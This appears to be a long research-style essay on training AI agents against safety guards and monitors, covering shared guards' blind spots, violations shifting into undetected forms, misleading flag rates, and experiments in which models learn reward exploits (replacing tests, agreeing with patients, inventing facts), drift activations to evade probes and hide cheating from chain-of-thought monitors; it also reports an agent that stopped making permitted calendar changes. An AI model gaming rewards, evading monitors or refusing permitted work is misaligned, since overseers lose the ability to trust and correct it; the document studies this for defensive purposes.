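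Yu's training did use the verdicts this way, and the agent kept much of what it learned with the gate off. An agent trained only on banking and travel tasks also improved on office tasks, making forbidden calls in 16.7% of attempts, down from 34.8% before training. The office tasks had their own rules, though some resembled the travel rules. Such an agent is safer without a guard than it was before training, but it still makes forbidden calls in one attempt in six, which is far too often to go without one.

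### One text for two models

Most guards learn a fixed list of risks, so changing the rules means retraining the guard. Some newer guards take the written policy as input. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards that receive a policy of 1 to 100 rules with an agent's trajectory, then write an analysis and list the rules the agent broke. If a user asks the agent to email a contract to an outside lawyer, the guard should pass the email under a policy that permits this and flag it under one that keeps files inside the company.

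To teach this, the researchers built pairs of examples in which only the policy changed, and other pairs in which only the agent's behaviour changed. On their own test set, the four-billion-parameter guard had a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 4% (calculated from the published precision). On DynaBench, a separate test with different rules, its recall was 73% and its false positive rate was 29%. The guard can follow new rules, but much less reliably than rules like those it was trained on.

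A company may have dozens of policies, only a few of which apply to a given task. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard to read short descriptions of the available policies, retrieve the full text of up to five, and then judge the trajectory. During reinforcement learning, the guard received separate rewards for retrieving the right policy and for giving the right safety label. The rate at which it retrieved the right policy rose from about 94% to 98.5%.

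With these guards, a developer could give the same text to a large model, which would apply it to training attempts, and to a smaller, faster model, which would apply it to live tool calls. This is an inference from what the guards can do, since neither paper reports training an agent on its guard's verdicts.

Giving two models the same text does not ensure that they will interpret it the same way, because some of what a guard enforces depends on its weights, regardless of the policy's wording. When Feng, Ding and colleagues gave their test policies to Qwen3Guard, which has its own fixed categories of risk, it caught only 27% of the violations. Even RePolicy's accuracy depends mostly on training. Its average score for detecting unsafe behaviour, which combines precision and recall, was 88.2, compared with 85.8 for a version trained without choosing policies.

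The agent can also receive the policy text directly. *Sapien* (2026) generates a policy from each user request, enforces it on tool calls, and adds it to the agent's context so that the agent can plan around it. The agent and the check then use the same specification without retraining.

### Which gains need the same weights

Shared weights would probably reduce blocked calls the most, partly because the agent would learn to treat the guard's mistakes as rules. Suppose a guard wrongly flags emails to the user's own second address. An agent trained on its verdicts learns not to send them, so the same guard has less to block at runtime. A different guard with the same written rules would have its own false alarms, which the agent has not learned to avoid. The lower block rate with shared weights could also reflect violations that the guard fails to detect.

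If training and deployment share the same written rules, a developer has to write and audit them only once, even if the guards have different weights. Yu's gate gives the rule behind each denial, which helps the developer find faulty rules. Of 71 successful training attempts that the gate counted as violations, 26 were cases in which it had refused the change the user requested. A developer who finds a rule that causes such refusals can correct it once for both training and deployment. If the two also share weights, the developer doesn't have to train, test and host a second guard.

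How quickly a guard can score training attempts depends on its size, not on whether it also runs in deployment. Nine seconds per verdict is within the range for the four-billion-parameter AgentDoG guard. At that speed, judging 100,000 attempts one at a time would take about 250 hours, though a developer would normally process many at once. Judging each of twenty calls per attempt would take twenty times as long.

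A developer can use a larger guard during training than at runtime because no user is waiting. The extra size can matter a great deal. The table gives recall minus false positive rate for the AdaGuard models, calculated from the published results.

| Guard size (parameters) | Own test set | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 4 billion | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion | 0.79 | 0.54 |

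The smallest guard would give almost no useful signal on unfamiliar rules. If a developer chose it for speed at runtime and then reused its weights in training, the agent could learn very little.

Safer behaviour in unguarded settings comes from training. It doesn't depend on sharing a guard, because those settings have no runtime guard for the training guard to match.

### What a shared specification passes on

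If the specification lacks a rule, neither training nor the runtime guard will enforce it, even if two different models apply the specification. Yu's banking gate can let through a payment that an attacker requested if the recipient already appears in the account's history. Training treats such a payment as compliant, the gate permits it at runtime, and the reported violation rate doesn't count it. The same applies to the unfulfilled obligations that Feng and colleagues studied. If the specification never requires the agent to delete its copy of a secret key, neither training nor the runtime guard will correct the agent for keeping it.

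Training with an incomplete safety check can make the dangers it doesn't cover more likely. *ShieldNN* (2020) used a filter to keep a simulated car away from obstacles. Cars trained with the filter hit the curb more often than cars trained without it, in both training and testing, because the filter did not cover curbs.

Overly strict rules also do more damage when the agent learns them. On travel tasks, Yu's gate reduced the untrained agent's completion rate from 33.3% to 19.0%. Switching the gate off would undo that loss, but the trained agent completed only 16.7% even with the gate off. It had stopped creating calendar events. Every travel test task that involved making a change required one, so its success on those tasks fell from 64.3% to zero.

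Yu attributes this partly to the training examples. To learn when a tool is allowed, an agent needs examples of both permitted and forbidden uses. Limiting the number of forbidden examples for each tool raised overall completion to 43.9% but left travel completion at 16.7%. The gate's rules can also keep the agent from learning permitted uses, because an attempt that the gate wrongly rejects never becomes an example to imitate. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's successful attempts through the gate before training, to find legitimate calls that the gate refuses.

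When the rules change, a guard that takes a written policy can apply the new version to the next call, but the agent's weights reflect the old one until it is retrained. *LiSA* (2026) notes that repeatedly retraining a guard is often impractical, and instead improves a fixed guard by organising occasional user reports into reusable guidance. Such methods let a guard change quickly, but each change can move it further from the agent trained on its earlier verdicts.

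If the company adds a ban on sending customer lists to contractors, the agent may keep trying to send them. The guard will block the calls, and the rise in blocks will alert the developer. If the company instead lifts a ban on emailing invoices to its accountant, the guard will permit the calls, but the agent may never make them. The guard's log will show nothing wrong, because the agent has proposed nothing to block. The developer would notice only by checking whether the invoices were sent.

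## Why can a shared guard leave the same violations undetected twice?

A guard will miss some violations even if its specification covers every danger. If the same guard provides the safety reward and checks the agent at runtime, the violations it misses can go unpenalised in training and unblocked in deployment.

Suppose an agent without safety training commits one violation in each of 200 tasks out of 1,000. A guard, G, has 90% recall, so it catches 180 violations and misses 20. If the developer uses G only at runtime, those 20 get through. Now suppose the developer first trains the agent on G's verdicts, and training removes every violation that G catches. The agent still commits the 20 that G misses. Running G at runtime blocks none of them, so 20 violations still get through.

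The developer might have expected only two violations to go undetected, because two checks that each miss 10% of violations together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated. An independent guard with 90% recall would let through only 2 of the trained agent's 20 violations, but a guard that misses half of what G misses would let through 10.

Training might also change how the agent breaks the rules. Suppose only 130 of the 180 violations that G catches disappear, and the other 50 turn into forms that G misses. The agent then commits 70 violations, and G misses every one. The table shows how many violations get through in each case, assuming all three guards have 90% recall on the untrained agent.

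| Effect of training on G | Violations attempted | Past G | Past a guard that misses half of what G misses | Past an independent guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Removes all 180 that G catches | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Removes 130 and moves 50 into forms G misses | 70 | 70 | 35 | 7 |

These figures are invented, and 90% recall may be optimistic. The four-billion-parameter guard in *AgentDoG 1.5* had a recall of about 80% on ATBench. At that recall, the shared guard would let through 40 violations even if none changed form, while an independent guard of the same quality would let through 8.

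Assuming full independence is also optimistic. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven safety monitors on harmful requests to a chat model. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

### When the runtime guard has nothing left to catch

The example assumes that G's misses are systematic. For instance, G might never catch passwords pasted into a calendar invitation. If its misses were random, training would still discourage every kind of violation, and G would have a separate 90% chance of catching each remaining violation at runtime.

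With the same 90% recall, one guard could therefore leave almost no violations after training while another leaves 20. Real guards probably fall between these extremes, but StepGuard's accuracy barely changed between repeated runs, which suggests that many of its errors would recur.

The same guard weights can produce different verdicts in training and at runtime. A guard that judged whole trajectories in training might react differently to a single tool call at runtime. The developer could also choose a stricter threshold at runtime. If G gives the calendar leak a 30% probability of being unsafe, a training threshold of 50% passes it, but a runtime threshold of 25% blocks it. The stricter threshold also causes more false alarms.

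A runtime guard can also be largely redundant when it wasn't used to train the model. Karne took 647 harmful requests and wrote versions of each that stated the same aim more or less bluntly. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open chat model, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. The monitors also flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. Among the indirect versions, their flag rates were 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests Gemma refused as for requests it answered. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones.

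Many of those catches added nothing, because the model would have refused anyway. Karne's experiment used chat requests, not tool calls, but it suggests that it is better to calculate a runtime guard's recall only on what the model would actually do. In the example, G's recall is 90% on the untrained agent and 0% on the trained one, though G has not changed.

### How violations move into the blind spot

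Training can replace some violations that G catches with violations that G misses, even if nothing in training favours the missed ones. The untrained agent behaves safely in 800 of the 1,000 tasks, commits a violation that G catches in 180, and commits one that G misses in 20. When training removes the 180 caught violations, the agent has to do something else in those tasks. If it chooses among its other behaviours in the same proportions as before, it will behave safely in about 976 tasks and commit a violation that G misses in about 24, only four more than before training.

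A shift of 50 would probably require the missed violations to earn more reward than safe behaviour. Suppose a coding agent has to add a change to a company's shared code, and the developer multiplies task success by G's verdict. The agent has three options:

- It can ask for the required review, which arrives in time in 60% of attempts, for an average reward of 0.6.
- It can skip the review, which always gets the change in, but G flags it and the reward is 0.
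- It can approve its own change from a second account, which also always works. If G misses this, the reward is 1.

The untrained agent may almost never approve its own change, but once it does so in training, the algorithm will reinforce that behaviour over waiting for a reviewer. Leaking the password, by contrast, does not help the agent summarise the inbox, so a summary with an undetected leak earns no more than a safe one. Migration is therefore most likely when breaking a rule helps the agent finish its task.

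In coding experiments, Wong and colleagues trained models against a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The models first exploited the probe's existing errors and only later learned to evade it by changing their activations. Migration could therefore plausibly start in the gaps a guard has before training.

Migration can make the same training helpful for an agent that runs without a guard but harmful for one that runs behind G. If 50 violations migrate, the unguarded agent commits 70 violations instead of 200, but the number that get past G rises from 20 to 70. In the second case, the developer would have been safer using G only at runtime, at least if the violations are equally serious.

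### Why a falling flag rate can mislead

Before training, the developer can use G's flags to estimate how often the agent breaks the rules. If we ignore false alarms, G flags 180 tasks, and dividing 180 by its recall of 0.9 gives the correct total of 200. After training, G flags nothing, so the same calculation gives zero. The true number is 20 if no violations moved, 70 if 50 did, and 200, the same as before training, if all 180 did.

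The estimate fails because it uses G's recall on the untrained agent. To correct it, the developer would have to find the trained agent's violations without using G.

Zhou and Tao (2026) found this ambiguity in a coding experiment, reported in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems in which it could pass the one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. Hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, showed when the model had not solved the general problem.

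Their monitor relied on such a shortcut being available as soon as the model reads the problem. It cut the model's written reasoning short, had the model answer from that point, and checked whether the model had already settled on its final answer. The earlier the model settled, the higher its suspicion score and the lower its reward. The researchers trained three models with a version that cut the reasoning at a single early point and three with a version that used five points.

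At the end of training, the median suspicion score was zero in all six runs. Answers that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one made up 9–16% of the total in three runs and 88–94% in the other three. The models in the latter three had learned to begin with generic planning and settle on an answer later. In one run, all 128 sampled answers opened with nearly the same sentence about reading the test cases.

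A lower score did not mean less cheating. With the single cut, the run where the model cheated most had the lowest average score, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two runs.

Six runs are too few to show how often training goes wrong in this way. The penalty also made a low score easy to reach, because it compared each attempt only with others at the same problem. But the experiment shows that the same score can accompany either outcome. Zhou and Tao tested another probe whose score was almost zero from the first recorded step, because during training they read it at a different point than in their initial tests. All three models trained with it cheated in more than 95% of answers. A developer who relied on the score alone could have concluded that the agent was behaving well when the monitor was not working.

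A rise in the flag rate is more informative than a fall. If G flags a trained agent more often and G's false alarm rate has not changed, the agent has probably returned to a kind of violation that G detects. A fall could mean that the agent has stopped breaking the rules or that it now breaks them in ways G misses.

### When the same guard still helps

Training rarely removes everything a guard catches. Suppose it removes 80% of the 180 violations that G catches, and none change form. The agent then commits 56 violations, of which G catches 36 and misses 20. Running G is worthwhile, because without it all 56 would get through.

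G's recall on this agent has fallen to 36 out of 56, or 64%. More generally, if G's original recall is q and training removes a share k of the violations it catches, its recall on the trained agent is

q(1 − k) / (1 − qk).

The next table applies this formula to the example.

| Share of caught violations removed | Violations left | Blocked by G | Past G | G's recall on the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
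| 0% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| 50% | 110 | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 80% | 56 | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| 95% | 29 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The better the training works, the fewer violations G catches at runtime. But the number that get past G stays at 20, so without migration, training on G does not make the guarded agent more dangerous by this count. An independent guard with 90% recall would let through about 6 of the 56 violations if used alone, and the two guards together would let through only 2.

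The final agent in *AgentDoG 1.5* still handled about 41% of Agent-SafetyBench tasks unsafely, so a shared guard that misses every violation left after training is probably an extreme case. However, the share of those failures that the guard would detect is unknown.

The same guard also helps when attackers cause behaviour that training never covered. Suppose every planted instruction in training came in an email, and an attacker now hides one in an invoice. The agent might follow it and forward the password file, even though it has learned to ignore such instructions in emails. G can still block the call, because the forwarded file is the same whichever document caused the agent to send it.

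If such attacks cause 40 new violations and G has 90% recall on them, it stops 36 and misses 4. The 20 violations that remain from ordinary tasks get through either way, so the total is 24 with G and 60 without it. G can also catch old behaviour that returns when the developer later trains the agent for another purpose.

That protection disappears if the attacker knows which violations G misses. The attacker could then tell the agent to put the passwords into a calendar invitation. The runtime check would miss this, and training on G would never have penalised the agent for doing it.

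### Selecting with a test and training against it

Using a safety test to choose between models can have a very different result from training a model to pass the test. Matt MacDermott argued this in a 2025 post, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. The monitors in that title read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but the argument applies to any test.

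MacDermott supposes that a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. The developer has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to a misaligned model's weights can make it pass.

If the developer trains 100 models with random ideas from the list, about 10 will be aligned and 90 misaligned. Nine of the aligned models pass, and so do nine of the misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, which means the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

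Now suppose the developer trains each model with a penalty for failing the test. The misaligned models may learn to pass while remaining misaligned. If they do, nearly every model passes, and a passing model has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. This figure assumes that the penalty teaches misaligned models to pass and makes none of them aligned, whereas the 50% follows from the test's accuracy.

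One reply to MacDermott is that the penalty might also produce more aligned models. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, includes both effects:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass, if aligned) / P(pass, if misaligned)] × odds(aligned).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example, it is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The initial odds of alignment are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1, or a 50% probability. Training can lower the likelihood ratio and raise the initial odds, and the odds after a pass are the product of the two. The last two rows of the next table use invented figures to show how training could raise that product.

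| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training that only teaches models to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training that makes more models aligned but ruins the test | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Training that makes more models aligned and weakens the test | 40% | 3 | 67% |

If training makes the test worthless, training must raise the share of aligned models above 50% to do better than selection. If the test's likelihood ratio falls only to 3, a share above 25% is enough. Training also has an advantage when a developer can afford only one model, because selection is of little use without a second model.

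Experiments have had mixed results. In the longer training runs in *HACKTRACE*, models penalised by one monitor stopped cheating entirely, while models penalised by another, fitted on the same labels, cheated in 50.9% of attempts. When the penalty was halved, the first monitor did worse than the second. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by the research group FAR in which models trained against a lie detector lied more than 85% of the time if it caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time if it caught more than about 80%. Those thresholds probably depend on the task, but they suggest that a guard's quality affects which of the two effects is larger.

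### From whole models to single actions

The odds formula also applies to an agent's actions. Suppose G has a false positive rate of 5% and judges one action in each of the 1,000 tasks. The untrained agent's odds of a safe action are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. G passes 95% of safe actions and 10% of unsafe ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the odds that an action it passes is safe are 38 to 1. The table compares these odds with those for the trained agents, assuming that the independent guard has the same false positive rate.

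| Agent | Runtime guard | Odds before the check | Likelihood ratio | Unsafe share of passed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | G | 4 to 1 | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| Trained, no migration | G | 49 to 1 | 0.95 | 2.1% |
| Trained, 50 violations moved | G | 13.3 to 1 | 0.95 | 7.3% |
| Trained, 50 violations moved | Independent | 13.3 to 1 | 9.5 | 0.8% |

G blocks 5% of the trained agents' safe actions and none of their violations, so its likelihood ratio on those agents is below 1. In this extreme case, running G does slightly more harm than good. By this measure, training on G and then running it is better than running it on the untrained agent only if at most four violations move into the blind spot.

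MacDermott's selection works because a failed model is discarded and has no influence on the next one. A blocked agent, however, usually continues the same task, and it may know why the guard objected. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) presents a guard trained to give agents such feedback so that they can revise unsafe plans. The revised plan will often be safer, but an agent that still intends to send the passwords might switch from email to a calendar invitation. Feedback can therefore push behaviour into the guard's blind spot within a single task, without any change to the agent's weights.

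Repeated attempts weaken the comparison further. If each attempt at a violation had an independent 10% chance of getting past G, an agent that tried five times would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule like Claude Code's, which brings in a human after three denials in a row, would limit retries and lower that chance to 27%.

Other differences favour training on a guard's verdicts. MacDermott's test looks for signs of a hidden property, so a misaligned model that passes is still dangerous. A guard judges the action itself, so the passwords stay safe even if an agent ignores the stranger's message only because training penalised it for obeying. An agent that learns to satisfy the guard therefore mostly does what the developer wants, except where the guard is wrong. Yu's trained agent, for example, fell for far fewer attacks than before training, even with the gate switched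 off.

MacDermott's argument applies most directly when a developer chooses among several finished agents, such as versions saved at different points in training. If G supplied the reward for all of them, the version that G scores highest may be the one that most exploits G's blind spot. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some checks for training and reserving others for evaluation. The reserved checks provide less evidence the more closely their errors match those of the training checks, so a different guard with the same blind spots would add little.

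## What happens to a monitor's accuracy when a model is trained against it?

A check reserved for evaluation is useful only if it still works on a model that has learned to satisfy a different check. Wong and colleagues tested this by comparing the accuracy of several monitors before and after training. Their model had no tools, and their monitors checked for exploits of a flawed reward, not unsafe actions. Their results are still some of the best evidence available, because the experiments on agents did not measure how training changed a guard's accuracy.

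### Three tasks with a loophole

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They ran each set-up ten times with the training data in a different order, because a model may find an exploit in one run and not in another. The model answered without writing out its reasoning first, so the monitors could use only its answers or its internal activations.

Each of the three tasks offered a way to earn reward without doing what the researchers wanted:

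- In the coding task, the model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could replace the function that ran the tests with its own version.
- In the medical task, a patient's question ended by suggesting a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, but it also earned half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient.
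- In the biography task, the model wrote a paragraph about a famous person and earned points for detail, accuracy and quality. Detail counted double, so the model could gain by inventing facts.

Without a monitor, the model learned the exploit in every run of the coding task. In the biography task, its average score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%.

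The researchers then added a penalty based on one of two kinds of monitor. The first was a judge, the language model Qwen3 235B, which rated each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of manipulating the evaluation. Its instructions described how the grading worked but did not mention the loophole. The second was a probe, trained on unrelated examples to recognise deception. If the monitor's score passed a threshold, the model lost as many points as a correct answer would earn. Most coding runs still ended with the model exploiting the loophole.

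### Why random errors did less harm

The researchers built their simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors matched or beat the real ones at both preventing exploits and preserving the model's progress in coding.

The researchers explain the 90% result by comparing average rewards. An exploit earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, if honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. These figures follow from the scoring rules. An exploit earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them nine times out of ten:

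3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for compiling, 3 more if it succeeds, and loses 3 if the monitor raises a false alarm:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

The table extends this arithmetic to the other monitors, using their recall and false positive rates from before training.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Average reward, exploit | Average reward, honest attempt |
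|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Only the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy makes honest attempts clearly more rewarding than exploits. The judge is 86% accurate but misses a third of exploits, so the two strategies earn almost the same reward under it. Some of the real monitors' failures may therefore come from low recall and have little to do with whether their errors followed a pattern.

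The 70% simulated monitor is a fairer comparison with the judge. It did at least as well as the judge, even though it caught only about as many exploits as the judge did before training and raised far more false alarms. This is probably because the judge became less accurate as the model learned, which cannot happen to a monitor whose errors are random. But 70% accuracy is not enough for a good monitor, since the exploit still earns more reward on average than honest work.

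### How the probe lost its accuracy

Models trained against the probe first exploited its existing errors and only later evaded it by changing their activations. To separate these effects, the researchers ran the probe on both the trained model's and the original model's activations for the same answers. The difference between the two scores shows how far the activations drifted.

The drift began when exploits were already common, and it lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was greatest at the layer the probe monitored. The model received no information about the probe except through the reward.

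This could be because the model learned to hide its exploits, or because repeated training on exploits changed how it represents them, so that they no longer resemble the deception the probe was trained to detect. The probe becomes less useful in either case.

Training the probe on exploits from the coding task itself helped. Wong and colleagues collected these exploits from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty. No exploits took hold and the activations did not drift. When they put the training data in seven new orders, the probe still suppressed exploits, but its scores drifted by 0.32, about as much as with the original probe. A probe could therefore be losing its ability to detect problems while a developer finds none in the model's behaviour.

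In another run, the researchers lowered the original probe's threshold so that it caught more exploits. The model never learned to exploit the loophole, but at the start of training the probe flagged about 60% of its answers, all wrongly. The model's activations drifted until these false alarms had almost disappeared. On a separate set of exploits, the probe's recall fell from 89% to 48%. The probe would probably have missed many exploits if the model had later begun to produce them.

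A guard that reads only the agent's text and tool calls cannot lose accuracy in this way. If its weights and settings stay fixed, training the agent does not change the guard's verdict on a given call. Its accuracy falls only if the agent's behaviour changes, as it did in the experiments with judges.

### Judges that the model had never trained against

The researchers tested four judges with the same instructions. The table shows the judges' results on saved coding answers before the researchers used any of them as a penalty.

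| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% |

Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 have almost identical scores, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training and allowed fewer exploits, though four judges are too few to establish a firm rule. Reasoning before the verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

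The most important result for a separate runtime guard is that training against one judge also lowered the accuracy of judges not used in training. In three runs where only Qwen3 235B supplied the penalty, its accuracy fell by 43%. Accuracy also fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, none of which were used in that training. These estimates are rough because there were only three runs. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2.5, for example, is 14% to 51%.

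Some of the drop may only reflect a higher share of exploits among the answers judged. Based on the published scores, about 37% of the saved answers were exploits. If every answer after training were an exploit, a judge's accuracy would equal its recall. In that case, even with unchanged recall, GLM 5.1's accuracy would fall from 85% to 67%, which could account for more than half of its loss. The same change would lower Kimi K2.5's accuracy by only about 5 percentage points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by about 3, so most of their losses must have come from exploits that were harder to recognise.

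A developer who trains an agent on one guard and deploys another therefore cannot rely on the second guard's original test scores. Kimi K2.5 started at 92% accuracy and would have ended at about 60%. That drop is closer to the earlier example of a guard that shares half of another's misses than to a fully independent one. A separate guard may be better than the training guard, but it can lose much of its accuracy even if it never affects the agent's reward.

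Wong and colleagues suggest the shared loss could be an artefact of weak judges or of the instructions. All four judges received the same instructions, so they may have shared a misunderstanding that better wording would remove. The loss is also not inevitable, since the unused detector in *HACKTRACE* still caught nearly all the cheats.

How much a model explores during training may matter too. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the paper on FAR's lie-detector experiment, also tested direct preference optimization (DPO). With DPO, lying rose only somewhat as the detector's recall fell, and it stayed far below the level with GRPO. This is probably because GRPO lets the model try new answers and learn which ones the detector misses, while DPO usually uses a fixed set of answers. Yu's encouraging results came from an agent trained with DPO, so they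 may not carry over to one trained with GRPO on the same verdicts.

### How heavy the penalty should be

If the penalty is too small, even a perfect monitor will fail to deter exploits. In the coding task, a penalty worth half a correct answer is 1.5 points. With that penalty, an exploit would earn 2 points every time, while an honest attempt that succeeded 35% of the time would average 1.55. In the experiments, training did not reduce exploits at all when the penalty weight or the monitor's recall was low. The model could keep exploiting without evading the monitor, because the exploit was worth more than the penalty.

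Heavier penalties were better at suppressing exploits. The researchers measured how much the monitor dominated what the model learned by dividing the average penalty early in training by the rest of the reward. The more it dominated, the fewer runs ended in exploits (a correlation of −0.65). But with probes, drift also tended to be greater when the monitor dominated more, though this relationship was much weaker (a correlation of −0.24).

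In the most extreme cases, the model stopped attempting the problems. In one set-up, the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the value of a correct answer. Almost every answer lost some points, so correctness had little influence on the reward. A useless answer that the probe did not flag could score higher than a genuine but wrong attempt that it did flag, and training reinforced the useless answer. Four in ten runs with this penalty collapsed in this way, but only 12 of the study's 670 runs did. GLM-4.7-Flash may have stopped calling functions for a similar reason in Loye and colleagues' experiment.

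Another option is to drop flagged attempts instead of penalising them. The difference shows in a group of four coding attempts where one solves the problem, one is honest but wrong, and two are exploits, of which the monitor catches one.

| Attempt | Reward with penalty | Advantage | Reward with dropping | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | +1.00 | 3.5 | +0.71 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −1.41 |
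| Exploit, missed | 3.5 | +1.00 | 3.5 | +0.71 |
| Exploit, caught | 0.5 | −1.00 | Dropped | None |

When the developer penalizes exploits that the monitor catches, the model learns to prefer ones it misses. If the developer instead drops caught exploits from training, the model is no longer pushed away from them, so there is less pressure to change whatever the monitor detected, but missed exploits still have a positive advantage. The experiments with probes fit this explanation. Dropping flagged attempts eliminated the drift in activations, but the model still learned exploits that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping flagged attempts brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

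When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every true exploit, the model still learned to exploit the loophole in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as an exploit only if it replaced the tests and also failed to solve the problem, so a correct solution that replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward. The model therefore learned to replace the tests, and nothing penalised it when it later stopped solving the problems. A guard that flags only completed leaks could leave a similar gap by passing the agent's failed attempts to send the passwords.

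Easier problems also reduced exploits. The model could initially solve about 20% of the original problems. When the researchers replaced them with a set of which it could solve 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in exploits fell from 100% to 60%. A plausible reason is that an exploit gains little advantage when most attempts in its group already earn full reward. Training for twice as long barely changed the result, so the easier problems did not just delay the exploit.

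### Better monitors for medical answers and biographies

The researchers used these findings to redesign the monitors for the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more exploits and replaced some hard training examples with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge, and for probes they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. The table shows how each design changed the exploit rate, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor.

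| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced exploits to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it. The new probe threshold raised recall from 18% to 75% and the false positive rate from 10% to 48%. That would be far too many false alarms at runtime, but the gap between the two rates, which matters more in training, grew from 8 to 27 percentage points.

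The biography probe had much less room to improve. Its new threshold raised recall from 62% to 68% and the false positive rate from 27% to 32%, so the gap between the two barely changed. Its recall on the exploits that emerged during training was about 30%. If its false positive rate stayed near 32%, it flagged invented biographies about as often as honest ones and gave the model almost no useful signal. Dropping flagged answers and adding easier examples, which helped elsewhere, slightly weakened this probe's effect.

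The improved judge stopped the biography exploit but did not fully restore accuracy. Wikipedia supported 32% of the model's claims, up from 23% before training, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole. Fixing the reward would have worked better than monitoring it. Wong and colleagues warn that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the training task, and report that no method fully removed exploits without some loss of performance.

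They recommend that developers who do need a monitor choose judges that are robust as well as accurate, and whose errors follow no common pattern. They also favour larger judges, high recall even if this means more false alarms, and, where practical, probes trained on examples from the task itself.

These recommendations are based on a study of one small model, and a larger one might find more sophisticated ways around a monitor. The loopholes were also known in advance and easy to label, which is rarely true of an agent's unsafe actions. The exploits directly raised the reward, so the results probably apply best to violations that help an agent finish its task, such as skipping a required review.

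### Restoring a monitor's usefulness

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought has more information, but this reasoning can become uninformative even if no monitor is used in training. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with flawed rewards. The models exploited the flawed rewards in 87% of answers on average, but a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits. One task, for example, asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote far too much.

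To remedy this, the researchers gave a language model a sample of attempts and scores, and it inferred what the hidden reward favoured and wrote a description. They trained the models again with this description in the prompt, and the models began to mention the flawed reward in their reasoning. Without the description, two combined measures of how well the monitor worked averaged 0.13 and 0.17 out of 1. With it, one measure rose by 0.24 and the other by 0.42. The researchers did not need to know the flaw in advance.

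In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to repair a model damaged by training against a monitor. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to pass a few visible coding tests while keeping its reasoning from alerting a monitor. The resulting model cheated in 86.3% of its answers on new problems, and the monitor, which read only the reasoning, caught 1.4% of the cheats.

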